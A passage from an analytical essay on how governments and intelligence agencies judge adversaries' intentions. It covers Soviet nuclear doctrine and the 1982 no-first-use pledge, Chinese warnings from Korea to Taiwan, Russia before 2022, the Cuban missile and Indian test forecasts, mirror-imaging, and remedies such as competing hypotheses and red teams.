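Hardly any of this reached the printed doctrine. Soviet officials never published the findings behind the 1972 briefing because they thought them too damaging to morale, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents. Later models were made to understate the destruction so that nuclear war would look less suicidal. The Soviet army had to train officers for nuclear war and couldn't easily tell them it would be pointless, so its textbooks were a poor guide to what its leaders believed. The Chinese army's secret bulletins of 1961 were likewise more sober than Chinese propaganda.

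Vocabulary added to the confusion. General Vladimir Dvorkin, who ran a missile research institute, told Hines that Soviet military experts used a phrase meaning "deterrence through terror" for American policy. They described their own policy as "not allowing" the United States to think it could attack without suffering a devastating reply. A reader who searched Soviet military writing for the word "deterrence" might have found it applied mainly to American policy and concluded that the Soviets rejected the idea.

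Team B was partly right. The Soviet Union did seek superiority in land-based missiles, and its strategists never accepted that being vulnerable was desirable. Until about 1980 it also kept the option of striking first if it saw an American attack coming. Hines's team judged that American officials had erred in the opposite direction on this point, because they had come to play down the chance of such a strike. The Soviet Union kept the option partly out of weakness. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired a scientific committee of the Soviet missile forces, calculated that the country could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles after absorbing a full attack. The missile forces' own institute estimated 10 per cent.

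The size of the Soviet arsenal, which had seemed to confirm Team B's reading, may be weaker evidence of Soviet strategy than it appeared. Burr and Savranskaya report that the defence industry delivered more weapons than the armed services had asked for, and that its managers resisted cuts because cuts would mean layoffs. If so, part of the build-up served to protect jobs. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had commissioned the study, was not convinced by this part of it.

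The interviews have weaknesses. Retired generals had strong reasons to present themselves as prudent, many were recalling events twenty years old, and Hines relied heavily on one of them, General Andrian Danilevich, for the General Staff's view. They also sometimes contradicted each other about the arsenal. Some insisted that the Soviet Union had deployed a system to fire its missiles automatically if its leaders were dead, while others said the army had rejected an automatic trigger as too dangerous. But the witnesses largely agreed on the main question, and they could not have taken part in a plan to win a nuclear war unless somebody believed it was possible.

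Hines's own experience in Washington shows how such evidence can be misread. In the early 1980s his colleagues widely believed that the Soviet army would use nuclear weapons almost casually. To counter this, he stressed how much the army had improved its plans for fighting without them. Some officials then took him to mean that Moscow was preparing to start a conventional war, which he did not believe.

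### The Soviet no-first-use pledge

On 15 June 1982 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, read the United Nations a message from Brezhnev promising that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. Like China's pledge of 1964, the promise was unconditional. The timing favored the Soviet Union, because NATO was preparing to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe, large crowds were marching against them, and four former American officials, including McNamara and Bundy, had just urged NATO to consider a similar policy.

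Many in the peace movement welcomed the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but most NATO governments dismissed it as propaganda. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had more troops and tanks in central Europe, and NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war. If both sides had given up first use, the Soviet Union would have kept its main advantage and NATO would have lost its means of countering it.

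After German reunification, the Defence Ministry in Bonn reviewed about 25,000 documents that the East German army had failed to destroy. The Cold War International History Project (1992) printed the ministry's report in English. The Pact had planned to attack deep into Western Europe. After an exercise in 1983, the year after the pledge, the East German defence minister described a first operation that would reach the French border in 13 to 15 days and the Spanish border by day 30 or 35. In a 1980 exercise, a single army group had about 840 battlefield nuclear weapons: 205 longer-range missiles, 380 shorter-range missiles and 255 bombs. Commanders used such weapons in a surprise first strike in numerous exercises, and in reply in others.

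Many readers took these papers as proof that the pledge was a lie. The Washington Examiner's *Combing the Cold War Archives*, an opinion piece, calls the plans "preventive / pre-emptive" nuclear war, but a preventive attack hits a rival that is not about to strike, while a pre-emptive attack tries to hit an enemy that is already preparing to fire. Hines's team argued that people who found a first-strike policy in the East German papers had confused it with pre-emption. Soviet planners assumed that NATO would start preparing its nuclear weapons first, and they meant to fire when they saw this happening.

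The Pact's 1964 war plan, found in Prague, fits this account on paper. According to the Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe*, the plan assumes that NATO strikes first and puts Pact troops in the Lyon area within nine days. But a scenario in which the enemy always starts is weak evidence of restraint. The German ministry noted that the Pact's exercises routinely began with NATO aggression but included little practice in defending against it. Some of the Soviet Union's allies were appalled by the prospect of such a war. The Washington Times (2006) reported that when Poland opened its Pact files, which included a scenario apparently drafted in 1979, Radek Sikorski said that the use of Polish territory in a nuclear exchange would have made his country a participant in its own destruction.

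Soviet officers told Hines that their country had followed a no-first-use policy since the mid-1970s and that Brezhnev had given up pre-emption in 1980. If that is true, Soviet leaders had made the decision before they announced the pledge. The East German papers slightly support this, because for some time after 1981 the exercise documents contain no plans for using nuclear weapons. But staffs routinely destroyed the papers of the largest exercises, and East German officers never saw the real Soviet plans. Nuclear strikes also reappeared in the exercises in 1988, in both attack and defence, while the pledge was still in force. During a NATO exercise in November 1983, Soviet commanders in East Germany put aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert.

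According to Hines, Soviet planners would have preferred, as soldiers, to strike first, but they were so pessimistic about managing it that they prepared mostly to launch on warning or to retaliate. The pledge was therefore probably honest in that Moscow did not intend to start an unprovoked nuclear war. It was a much less reliable guide to what Soviet forces would do in a crisis if their leaders believed NATO was about to fire. Those leaders judged NATO poorly. East German spies had obtained the alliance's war plans, which were essentially defensive, but the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* notes that East German and Soviet leaders read them as cover for a coming first strike.

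The Soviet Union promised not to use nuclear weapons first while its conventional forces were strong. Russia abandoned the pledge in 1993, once those forces had decayed and it needed nuclear weapons to make up for them. China's pledge looks more credible by comparison, because China kept it through decades in which its conventional forces were far inferior to American ones and the option of first use would have been useful.

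### Korea, 1950

By the end of September 1950, American troops fighting under the United Nations flag had driven the North Korean army back to the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas. Just after midnight on 3 October, Zhou Enlai summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and told him that China would intervene if American troops crossed the line, but not if only South Koreans did. India passed the warning on to Washington. American officials distrusted Panikkar because they thought he was too friendly to Beijing, and President Truman suspected the warning was an attempt to blackmail the United Nations just before a vote on Korea. American troops crossed the parallel within a week. On 19 October, Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu River into Korea by night.

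It was reasonable to suspect a bluff. Ten months earlier, on 16 December 1949, Mao had told Stalin that China needed three to five years of peace to rebuild its economy. According to the record of their talk in the Cold War International History Project's *The Cold War in Asia* (1995), Mao also said that Chinese troops near Burma and Indochina had alarmed the British and Americans. Stalin suggested that China could spread a rumour that it was preparing to cross the border, to "frighten the imperialists a bit". Had Washington been able to read this transcript, it would have had better grounds for ignoring Zhou than the ones it used.

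When Zhou made his threat on 3 October, the Chinese leaders had not decided whether to fight. In a message dated 2 October, released from the Russian archives in the 1990s, Mao told Stalin that it would be better not to send troops yet. He and his colleagues argued about it for most of the next two weeks. The threat was genuine in that they were seriously considering war and had been massing troops in Manchuria since the summer, but nobody, including Mao, could have said that day that China would certainly fight. An observer could reasonably have put the chance at one half, which should have been enough to make American commanders more careful about advancing to the Chinese border.

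### Chinese warnings as a series

In *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), a study for the American National Defense University, Godwin and Miller treat the 1950 warnings as an early, rudimentary form of a practice that China later made more regular. They rank Chinese statements by who issues them. A protest by a provincial official carries little weight, a Foreign Ministry statement more, and a statement in the name of the government most of all. Editorials in the People's Daily outrank its "commentator" articles. The wording also escalates, from telling an opponent that it is "playing with fire" to saying that China will "certainly counterattack". China uses both scales together, so an analyst watches for tougher language from more senior sources.

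They follow this most closely in the months before China attacked Vietnam in 1979.

| Date | Source | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 1978 | Regional officials | A protest over a border incident |
| 7 November | Foreign Ministry | China has shown restraint, which Vietnam should not mistake for weakness |
| 10 November | People's Daily editorial | Vietnam should not "turn a deaf ear to China's warnings" |
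| 13 December | Foreign Ministry | There is a limit to China's forbearance |
| 25 December | People's Daily editorial | Vietnam has "gone far enough" and should not complain later that it had no clear warning |
| 17 February 1979 | Chinese government | China is "forced to counterattack" |

Godwin and Miller think the November editorial showed that China was prepared to use force and that the one on 25 December conveyed a decision to do so. Both came at turning points in a larger quarrel, the first just after Vietnam signed a security treaty with the Soviet Union and the second as Vietnam's army was invading Cambodia. Vietnam could tell from the warnings that an attack was coming but not where or when, and China still achieved surprise on the battlefield, as it had in Korea.

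This is impressive, but they worked it out already knowing the outcome. The wording looks less decisive across all the major cases they discuss.

| Crisis | What China wanted to prevent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | American troops north of the 38th parallel | They crossed, and China went to war |
| India, 1961–62 | Indian posts in disputed territory | India kept advancing, and China attacked |
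| Vietnam, 1965–68 | An American invasion of North Vietnam | No invasion, and no Chinese war with the United States |
| Soviet border, 1968–69 | Soviet pressure on the border | Fighting |
| Vietnam, 1978–79 | Vietnamese expansion and border incidents | Vietnam invaded Cambodia, and China attacked |
| Taiwan, 1991, 1995–96, 1999 and 2003–04 | Moves towards formal independence | No declaration and no attack, though China fired missiles into nearby waters in 1995–96 |

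Four of the nine series of warnings ended in fighting. In 1999, after Taiwan's president described its relations with the mainland as those between states, China's warnings reached the highest levels of authority and sharpness, but no fighting followed. China may have been bluffing, or it may have been ready to fight and relieved not to have to, because Washington made clear that its policy had not changed and Taiwan's government backed away from the phrase. Both explanations fit the public record, and only Chinese archives could show which is right.

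The scale is therefore a better guide to when China regards a dispute as serious than to whether war will follow. War seems to depend at least as much on whether the opponent then does what China has warned it against as on the adjectives China uses.

### Russia before February 2022

Before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia issued both threats and reassurances. In July 2021 President Vladimir Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. In December his government published two draft treaties that would have barred Ukraine from NATO and required the alliance to withdraw its forces from countries that had joined since 1997. Putin said that Russia would take "military-technical" measures if the West did not change course. Meanwhile Russian officials repeatedly denied that they meant to invade, and on 15 February, nine days before the invasion, the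 Defence Ministry announced that some units were returning to base.

American and British officials had publicly predicted the invasion for weeks. They gave most weight to the troops and to preparations such as moving blood supplies towards the border. On 18 February an American diplomat put the number of troops at between 169,000 and 190,000, including Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine's government was doubtful, as were the French and Germans. The head of the French armed forces said afterwards that his analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options.

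The French were right about the expense but wrong to assume that Putin had made the same calculation. The airborne landing near Kyiv on the first morning suggests that he expected the capital to fall quickly. Russia's archives are closed, so historians can't yet say when he decided to invade. The draft treaties may have begun as a real attempt to bargain, but their terms were far beyond anything NATO could accept, which fits better with a government preparing an excuse for war.

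### What separated the true statements from the false

Zhou named a line on the map and said whose troops must not cross it, which gave Washington a way to avoid the war. Like any precise threat, his warning committed the speaker to act at a point others could see, so it was easy to check. Soviet textbooks on victory described no particular dispute or circumstances, so readers could infer little from them about a specific crisis. The Soviet pledge of 1982 was also perfectly specific, but a promise about nuclear war may not be tested until it is too late for anyone to object.

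Knowing the audience helps, but private statements are not always more truthful than public ones. Soviet generals gave their political leaders a truer picture of nuclear war than they gave their officers, because the leaders had to make decisions and the officers had to obey them. Zhou's private threat to an ambassador was real, but Russian officials falsely assured foreign governments, both in private and in public, that there would be no invasion. Asking what the speaker wanted the listener to do is more useful than asking whether the statement was private. China wanted American troops to stop, while Russia wanted Ukraine and its friends to react slowly.

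Preparations were the most helpful clue in 1950, 1979 and 2022, but the Soviet case shows the limits of relying on them. The Warsaw Pact spent decades ready to attack Western Europe and never did. A standing army is always preparing for something, so its annual budget reveals little about its plans for that year. Russia's build-up before the 2022 invasion was different because it could not last. Keeping that many troops in the field through a winter was what theorists call a costly signal, and moving blood supplies made sense only if commanders expected casualties soon.

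Judging whether an actor could bear a war produced the worst forecasts about Korea and Ukraine and the best one about the Soviet Union. China in 1950 was exhausted and Russia in 2022 had a great deal to lose, yet both fought. Soviet leaders had seen an estimate of 80 million dead and were frightened by it. The prospect of losses seems to restrain leaders when the losses would be enormous and leaders can't convince themselves they will avoid them, whereas in a conventional war they can still hope for a quick victory. Robert Johnson's 1963 forecast rested on the threat of China's destruction as a modern state, which may be why it held up on nuclear use but did less well on border fighting.

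### Cases that people remember

Analysts need to know how often warnings are followed by war. Korea and Ukraine are famous because governments ignored warnings and war followed, so a list of such cases will suggest that threats are usually serious. Such a list shows how often wars were preceded by warnings, which can be a very different rate. China gave some kind of warning before nearly all its major wars, but from 1958 until the early 1970s it also issued several hundred numbered "serious warnings" about American ships and aircraft near its coast, and it did not go to war over any of them. Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, then withdrew many of them and did not invade until February 2022.

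Godwin and Miller partly avoid the problem by including crises that ended without fighting. On their list, force followed a full series of warnings a little under half the time, but there are only nine cases, and four of them concern the same island. They also chose only major crises, which leaves out hundreds of routine warnings.

The political scientist Todd Sechser went further and compiled 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded something of another and threatened force, whether or not the threat worked. This is a much better basis for judging how often threats succeed. It still can't show how many were sincere, because when the target gives way, we never learn whether the other side would have attacked. The list is also limited to demands for change, while many of China's warnings were meant to prevent something. Successful warnings of that kind are easy to miss because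 nothing happens.

The archives are a biased sample. Historians can read East German war plans and question Soviet generals because both states collapsed. Governments that survive release less, release it later, and have no reason to reveal a successful bluff. What scholars know about hidden intentions therefore comes disproportionately from regimes that fell.

The outcome in Taiwan is still unknown, so it can't be the reason for choosing the case. A War on the Rocks article lists the evidence that China intends to attack: intelligence reports that its forces are preparing options for 2027, officials' statements that unification is imperative, and a growing military advantage near the island. The article argues that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because there is a conspicuous lack of signs that the government has decided on a military solution. The most telling sign would be China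 putting unification ahead of its other policy goals.

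## Mirror-imaging and other errors of the observer

The French analysts who doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022 were mirror-imaging when they assumed that Putin had weighed the drawbacks of an invasion as they had. Mirror-imaging can happen without deception by the other side, and better spying does not always prevent it, because observers make the mistake when they fill gaps in the evidence.

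### Filling the gaps

Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for his CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. He observed that analysts can follow agreed rules when judging whether an army division is ready to fight, so their answer is about as accurate as their data. No such rules exist for judging what a foreign government will do, so analysts rely on a mental model of how that government works, often without being aware of it. Heuer thought they usually form a picture first and then select the evidence that fits it, rather than building the picture from the evidence.

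Heuer explained mirror-imaging as a way that analysts fill gaps in their model of another government. For example, an analyst may know that a government can test a nuclear weapon but not how its cabinet weighs prestige against sanctions, and so assume that it weighs them as an American would. Heuer accepted that an analyst with no insight into the other government may have no alternative, but he warned against putting much confidence in the result.

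One of his examples is South Africa. In 1977 American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site there. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because South Africa had no enemy against which it could use a nuclear weapon effectively. They had considered only the uses that Americans had for such a weapon. South Africa went on to build six nuclear weapons. Its government later explained that in an emergency it had meant to press the Western powers into coming to its aid by revealing the weapons to them.

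Analysts can hold a wrong model for a long time. People easily absorb information that fits what they already believe, and tend to overlook the rest or explain it away. Analysts also get little feedback, and even when an event they predicted happens, they rarely know whether it happened for the reasons they gave. The CIA's early forecast of the date of China's first nuclear test was nearly right, although it relied on a facility mistaken for a reactor. More information may not help either. Heuer recounts an experiment in which the psychologist Paul Slovic gave eight experienced horse-race handicappers 5, 10, 20 and then 40 items of information about past races. Their predictions became no more accurate, but the handicappers became more confident in them.

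### Missiles in Cuba, 1962

On 19 September 1962 the American intelligence agencies issued an estimate of the Soviet military build-up in Cuba, judging that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles there. On 14 October a spy plane photographed the missile sites. Sherman Kent, who headed the board that had drafted the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), an article that was then secret.

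The analysts had no direct evidence of missiles. They saw large deliveries of air-defence and coastal weapons, and inferred that Moscow wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They considered missiles too, and agreed that these would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage. But Soviet leaders had been careful in earlier crises. The analysts also reasoned that these leaders must know how strongly Americans felt about Cuba, and would see that missiles might provoke the invasion they wanted to prevent.

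Kent denied that anyone had neglected the evidence. The CIA's inspector general later found that only eight of the thousand or more items from observers in the six months before 14 October related to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of these eight deserved real attention, and none of those had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong. Kent concluded that the analysts had missed the Soviet decision because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He saw some vindication in the outcome, since the United States reacted much as the analysts had expected and the Soviet leaders backed down. His defense is fair but incomplete. The analysts correctly forecast that the move would fail, but they treated this as a forecast that Khrushchev wouldn't try it.

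Some critics told Kent that he should have looked at the world through Soviet eyes. He compared this advice to telling pastry cooks about wheat flour. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a review in the CIA's journal, argues that Kent's analysts still failed to do it. They imagined a Soviet leader who was essentially a Western rational actor and understood American public opinion. Nobody seems to have questioned the assumption that Moscow knew how angry Americans were about Castro. Absher, who helped to draft the estimates as a junior analyst, also warns that adversaries may not believe that American warnings are serious.

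Khrushchev also saw the alternatives differently. According to Smith, he regarded the United States as aggressive and was very worried about losing Cuba to an invasion. He calculated that once the missiles were operational, they would deter the Americans from acting.

A simple calculation shows how much a fear of invasion could matter. Suppose Khrushchev valued a successful deployment at 10, a forced withdrawal at −20 and doing nothing at 0. He should then have sent the missiles only if he thought success at least 67 per cent likely. But suppose he also saw a 40 per cent chance that the Americans would otherwise invade, and valued the loss of Cuba at −20. Doing nothing would then be worth −8, and a 40 per cent chance of success would be enough to justify sending the missiles. The analysts had put the Soviet fear of an invasion in the first conclusion of their estimate, but used it only to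 explain the defensive weapons. Kent acknowledged that they hadn't argued that Moscow might want a still stronger deterrent.

The CIA's director, John McCone, had predicted the missiles in August. He reasoned that the Soviet Union would not send expensive anti-aircraft missiles to Cuba unless it had something important there to protect. McCone was also imagining a sensible Soviet planner, but he started by trying to explain a costly object, much as Allen Whiting did two years later with the tower at the Chinese test site.

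Soviet deception is another possible explanation for the failure. Heitchue (2022) describes how the Soviet army named the operation after a Siberian town and issued winter clothing to some units, so that even they would not guess where they were going. Deception also encourages mirror-imaging, because hiding the direct evidence forces the other side to rely more on its assumptions.

### India's tests, 1998

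India exploded three nuclear devices on 11 May 1998 and announced two more explosions two days later. American agencies had followed the Indian programme for years but failed to predict the tests. The CIA's director said, "We did not get it right. Period," in Tenet (1998), *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*. He had asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out why. Jeremiah's report was secret, but the government released its general content. Senator Richard Shelby, who thought the failure serious, called the report tough but fair in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Chairman Richard Shelby Comments on the Jeremiah Report* (1998).

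The Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party, took office in March 1998 after promising in its election manifesto to make India a nuclear-armed state. Jeremiah told reporters that analysts had treated the promise as campaign talk that politicians drop once they have to govern. They also could not see why India would give up economic benefits by testing. But the party meant what it said, and it had good reason to act before it lost power again, because its previous government had lasted 13 days and it now depended on a coalition of 14 parties. Jeremiah blamed the analysts' mistake on an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

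The analysts' rule about campaign promises is often good, and an observer would have been right to apply something like it to Mao's talk of nuclear war. But the Indian party's rhetoric was better evidence than the analysts' idea of India's economic interests, because it named a particular step that the new government could take within weeks, using devices its scientists had largely prepared.

India also made an effort to hide the preparations, having learned in 1995 that American satellites were watching its test site. With better insight into the party, the agencies might still not have known the date, but they would have had a reason to watch the site more closely.

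Post-mortems like these are also subject to hindsight bias. The CIA veteran Jack Davis writes in *Why Bad Things Happen* that once events have removed the uncertainty, critics exaggerate how well they would have done themselves. In one experiment, psychologists asked people to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to remember their estimates. For events they believed had happened, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. Heuer warns in his chapter on the subject that telling people to be more objective does not remove the bias. For the same reason, Robert Johnson's forecast of Chinese caution probably looks more obvious now than it did in 1963.

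### Treating the adversary as mad

When a forecast fails, an observer can change his mind about what the other side wants, what it believes, or how well it reasons. Blaming its reasoning is tempting because he can then keep his own view of the situation. Even Kent wrote of the "incredible wrongness" of the decision to send missiles to Cuba. He did suspect that Khrushchev had poor information, perhaps because the Kremlin trusted stolen documents more than its own ambassador, but he said little about whether the gamble might have made sense to someone who expected an invasion.

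The same observer can call an actor mad at one time and mirror-image him at another. *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen* (Campbell-Seremetis, 2020) reports that in early September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, lamented that the fate of millions depended on one man, Hitler, who was "half mad". Chamberlain met Hitler in the middle of the month, and on 19 September, in a letter that Yarhi-Milo quotes, he told his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He had gone from seeing Hitler as a lunatic to seeing him as a gentleman, when he needed to take more seriously the possibility that Hitler was quite capable of calculating and was lying to him.

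Thomas Schelling argued that looking irrational can be an advantage, because others will take a madman's threats seriously and see little point in threatening him. Campbell-Seremetis argues instead that leaders who seem mad are more likely to face threats or force, and that they do worse in negotiations. He also thinks "irrational" covers too many different things, since a fanatic who will accept any loss, a fool who misunderstands the situation and a man who acts erratically are dangerous in different ways.

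He tests the argument with two survey experiments, one about an imaginary crisis and the other about North Korea's nuclear weapons, and with a study of the Korean War. He argues that American officials in that war saw communist China as irrational and the Soviet Union as a reasonable adversary, and dealt with them differently. The comparison is good because the two were allies in the same war. But Chinese armies were fighting Americans, while the Soviet Union hid its small part in the air war. That could explain much of the difference in treatment, whatever officials believed about China's rationality.

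Roseanne McManus, another political scientist, studied which leaders the press described as crazy. She found that such a reputation tends to weaken a leader's ability to deter challenges, though it may sometimes help in a crisis. Campbell-Seremetis objects that press descriptions may not match what officials believed. Both suggest that a leader takes a considerable risk by cultivating an image of madness.

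Believing that an adversary is mad also makes a preventive attack look more attractive. If the threat of retaliation can't restrain a government, the only safe course is to take away its weapons. Some of the interest in bombing China's nuclear plants in 1963 seems to have come from the idea that Mao might not mind losing half his people. An observer who thought he would mind a great deal could rely on deterrence, which was already in place and didn't require an attack.

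### Was it mirror-imaging to expect a large Chinese arsenal?

In 1963 Johnson thought China would most likely move slowly towards a major arsenal, but for about half a century China did not move towards one. American strategists of the time worried a great deal about whether enough weapons would survive a surprise attack, and their usual answer was to build more. Chinese leaders evidently thought that a few surviving weapons, or even an enemy's doubt about whether any would survive, would be enough to deter an attack. Johnson seems to have assumed that China would judge how many weapons it needed the way American strategists did.

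But there were other grounds for the forecast, since both superpowers had built large arsenals and China did want intercontinental missiles. Johnson also described a limited force as a plausible alternative, so he had not simply failed to imagine one. His mistake may have come more from comparing China with the wrong countries. Britain, already a nuclear power in 1963, never had more than several hundred warheads, and neither did France later. An analyst who expected China to behave like a medium-sized nuclear power would have been much closer than one who expected it to behave like a smaller Soviet Union.

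Johnson's other assumption was that Chinese leaders would consider the consequences of nuclear war and be deterred by them. An American might assume the same about himself, but this assumption was safer because it required much less similarity between the two sides. Governments differ widely in how many weapons they consider enough, but hardly any want to be destroyed. Johnson also checked the assumption against China's conduct in earlier crises, and Alice Hsieh's work on the secret army bulletins supported it.

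That check did not guarantee a correct estimate, since Kent's analysts had also looked at the Soviet record, found it cautious, and been wrong. The cases differ in how large a mistake the other side would have had to make. Khrushchev only had to misjudge how Washington would react to a secret deployment, which is easy to do. Mao would have had to fire a nuclear weapon at a country that could destroy his own and believe that it would not respond. The assumption that others reason as the observer does seems to hold best when one choice is disastrous from almost any point of view.

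### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

Keren Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of which evidence observers actually use to judge an adversary's intentions. According to the capabilities thesis, they look at its military power and changes in that power. According to the behaviour thesis, they look at other kinds of costly action, such as invading a weaker country or signing a binding treaty. Her own selective attention thesis is that the evidence used depends on the observer. Leaders notice what fits their expectations and theories, and give great weight to vivid experiences such as a personal meeting. Intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, which is usually counting weapons.

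She tested these explanations on three periods, using the archival documents and intelligence reports together with interviews of former officials.

| Period | What persuaded the leaders | What the intelligence agencies relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Britain on Germany, 1934–39 | Meetings with Hitler, his promises, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia | The pace of German rearmament |
| United States on the Soviet Union, 1977–80 | Soviet interventions in Africa and Afghanistan | The balance of strategic forces |
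| United States on the Soviet Union, 1985–88 | Summits, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and reforms at home | Soviet forces and the economy behind them |

President Carter's advisers drew opposite conclusions from the same events. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia in 1978, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw the intervention as part of a larger Soviet plan. He sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant but did not mention Soviet weapons. Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, saw only opportunism. Carter wavered until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and then said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more dramatically than anything before. He had met the Soviet leader Brezhnev in Vienna six months earlier and felt that they understood each other. When Brezhnev claimed that the Afghan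 government had invited the troops, Carter took it as an insult to his intelligence. Vance thought the invasion was mainly defensive, so even an action with such serious consequences for the Soviet Union did not settle his disagreement with Brzezinski.

Something similar happened in the other direction under Reagan. He met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits between 1985 and 1988, came to like him, and by the end thought Soviet aims had changed. He was also impressed when people he had privately named to Gorbachev began to get permission to leave the Soviet Union. His Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, saw the treaties and withdrawals but never changed his mind. The intelligence agencies did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. In an estimate published five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned that the Warsaw Pact might attack Western Europe without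 provocation.

The agencies' method was also partly circular. They used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project how many weapons the Soviet Union would build, and then used the projections as evidence of its intentions. In the 1980s they overestimated Soviet strategic forces, and Yarhi-Milo thinks this helped lead them to exaggerate Soviet hostility. Britain's military chiefs had made the opposite mistake with the same method in April 1938, when they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

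She found strong support for selective attention in all three cases. The behaviour thesis explained leaders' judgments moderately well, while the capabilities thesis explained them poorly but fitted the agencies' judgments. She studied only Western democracies observing dictatorships, because the archives of dictatorships contain too little about how their leaders judged others. She didn't test whether the observers were right, but nearly everyone agrees that Chamberlain was wrong about Hitler, and most historians think Reagan was broadly right about Gorbachev. Both men trusted the impressions they formed in person, so a leader's confidence after such a meeting is poor evidence of the other side's intentions by itself.

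Her findings help explain the American argument over China. No American president met Mao until 1972, so the most vivid evidence was his remark about half of mankind and the memory of Chinese attacks in Korea. The analysts who expected caution reasoned largely from China's military weakness, as her account of intelligence agencies would predict. They were right, but the same reasoning might have led them to expect aggression as China grew stronger, whatever its leaders intended.

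### Hawks, doves and private messages

Experiments have since tested some of these patterns on more people. For *The Price of Peace* (2020), Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Learning of a costly Iranian concession increased trust mostly among people who needed the least reassurance to begin with. Hawks, who needed the most, changed their views least, so the costly signals pushed the two groups further apart.

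Two observers can disagree more about a state's intentions after seeing the same concession if they interpret it differently. Suppose a hawk thinks a state is 60 per cent likely to be hostile and a dove thinks it 20 per cent likely. If both believe a hostile state is a third as likely as a benign one to make the concession, Bayes' rule lowers the hawk's estimate to 33 per cent and the dove's to 8, so the gap narrows from 40 points to 25. But if the hawk believes a hostile state would make the concession just as readily, in order to deceive, his estimate stays at 60 per cent while the dove's still falls to 8, and the gap widens to 52 points. The hawk may be protecting a prejudice, or he may have a sensible theory about deception. It is useful to ask him which concession a hostile state would refuse to make, because if he can't name one, no behaviour could reassure him.

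In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019), Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min used statistical methods to analyse more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when Khrushchev was trying to force Western troops out of the city. They measured how Soviet public statements, private statements and material actions affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Actions had the most influence, followed by private statements, then public ones. The greater influence of private statements fits poorly with the theory that public threats carry more weight because the speaker has more to lose by abandoning them. Katagiri and Min think public statements are noisier because governments make so many of them to so many audiences, whereas a private message can be precise.

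Their study and Yarhi-Milo's both find that leaders take private words seriously, but actions mattered somewhat more consistently in Berlin than in her cases. One likely reason is that judging whether an opponent will stand firm this month is a narrower task than judging what it wants over decades, and troop movements are more relevant to the narrower task. Neither study shows that private messages are more truthful than public ones, and Hitler's private messages to Chamberlain were not.

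### Do the remedies work?

Smith concludes from the Cuban case that knowing about mental traps is not enough to avoid them, since Kent knew about nearly all of them. Heuer recommended that analysts identify the assumptions a conclusion most depends on and try to disprove them. In 1962 this would have meant asking what evidence there was that Khrushchev understood the American mood.

Heuer also developed the analysis of competing hypotheses. As the National Academies describe it, analysts list all the reasonable explanations and test each one against the evidence, instead of looking for support for a favourite. They keep the explanation with the least evidence against it. For China in 1964, one hypothesis might be that it wanted the bomb for retaliation, and another that it wanted to coerce its neighbours. Talk of paper tigers fits both, so an analyst should set it aside. The army's secret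 instructions to hide and disperse fit retaliation somewhat better. The method resembles applying Bayes' rule without numbers, and it at least makes it harder to treat evidence that fits every hypothesis as support for one of them.

*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with others who used no particular method, on an artificial problem with known probabilities. The trained group judged the usefulness of information better, but their final estimates were slightly less accurate. Correcting the analysts' estimates so that the probabilities added up to 100 per cent, and then averaging them, cut the average error by 61 per cent. The group was small, and the problem had little in common with judging a foreign cabinet's intentions. The method may still help analysts think of possibilities they would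 have missed, but there is little evidence that it makes them more accurate.

A red team is a group that plays the part of the enemy. Jeremiah recommended using red teams after the Indian tests, and Tenet called for a permanent system of exposing analysis to contrary views. Kent was scornful of the idea. He recalled an intelligence service that recruited former communists to act as a Kremlin staff. They soon produced perfect Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, which the real Soviet leaders would never have considered. A red team's value depends on how well it knows the particular people it imitates, and without that knowledge it may only replace one stereotype with another.

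Outside reviewers need less of this knowledge, because their job is to find the assumptions that insiders no longer notice. Heuer describes a CIA office that sent each research report to three experienced analysts from other branches who did not specialize in the subject. He thought their distance from the subject made them better at spotting hidden assumptions, though he offers no measurements.

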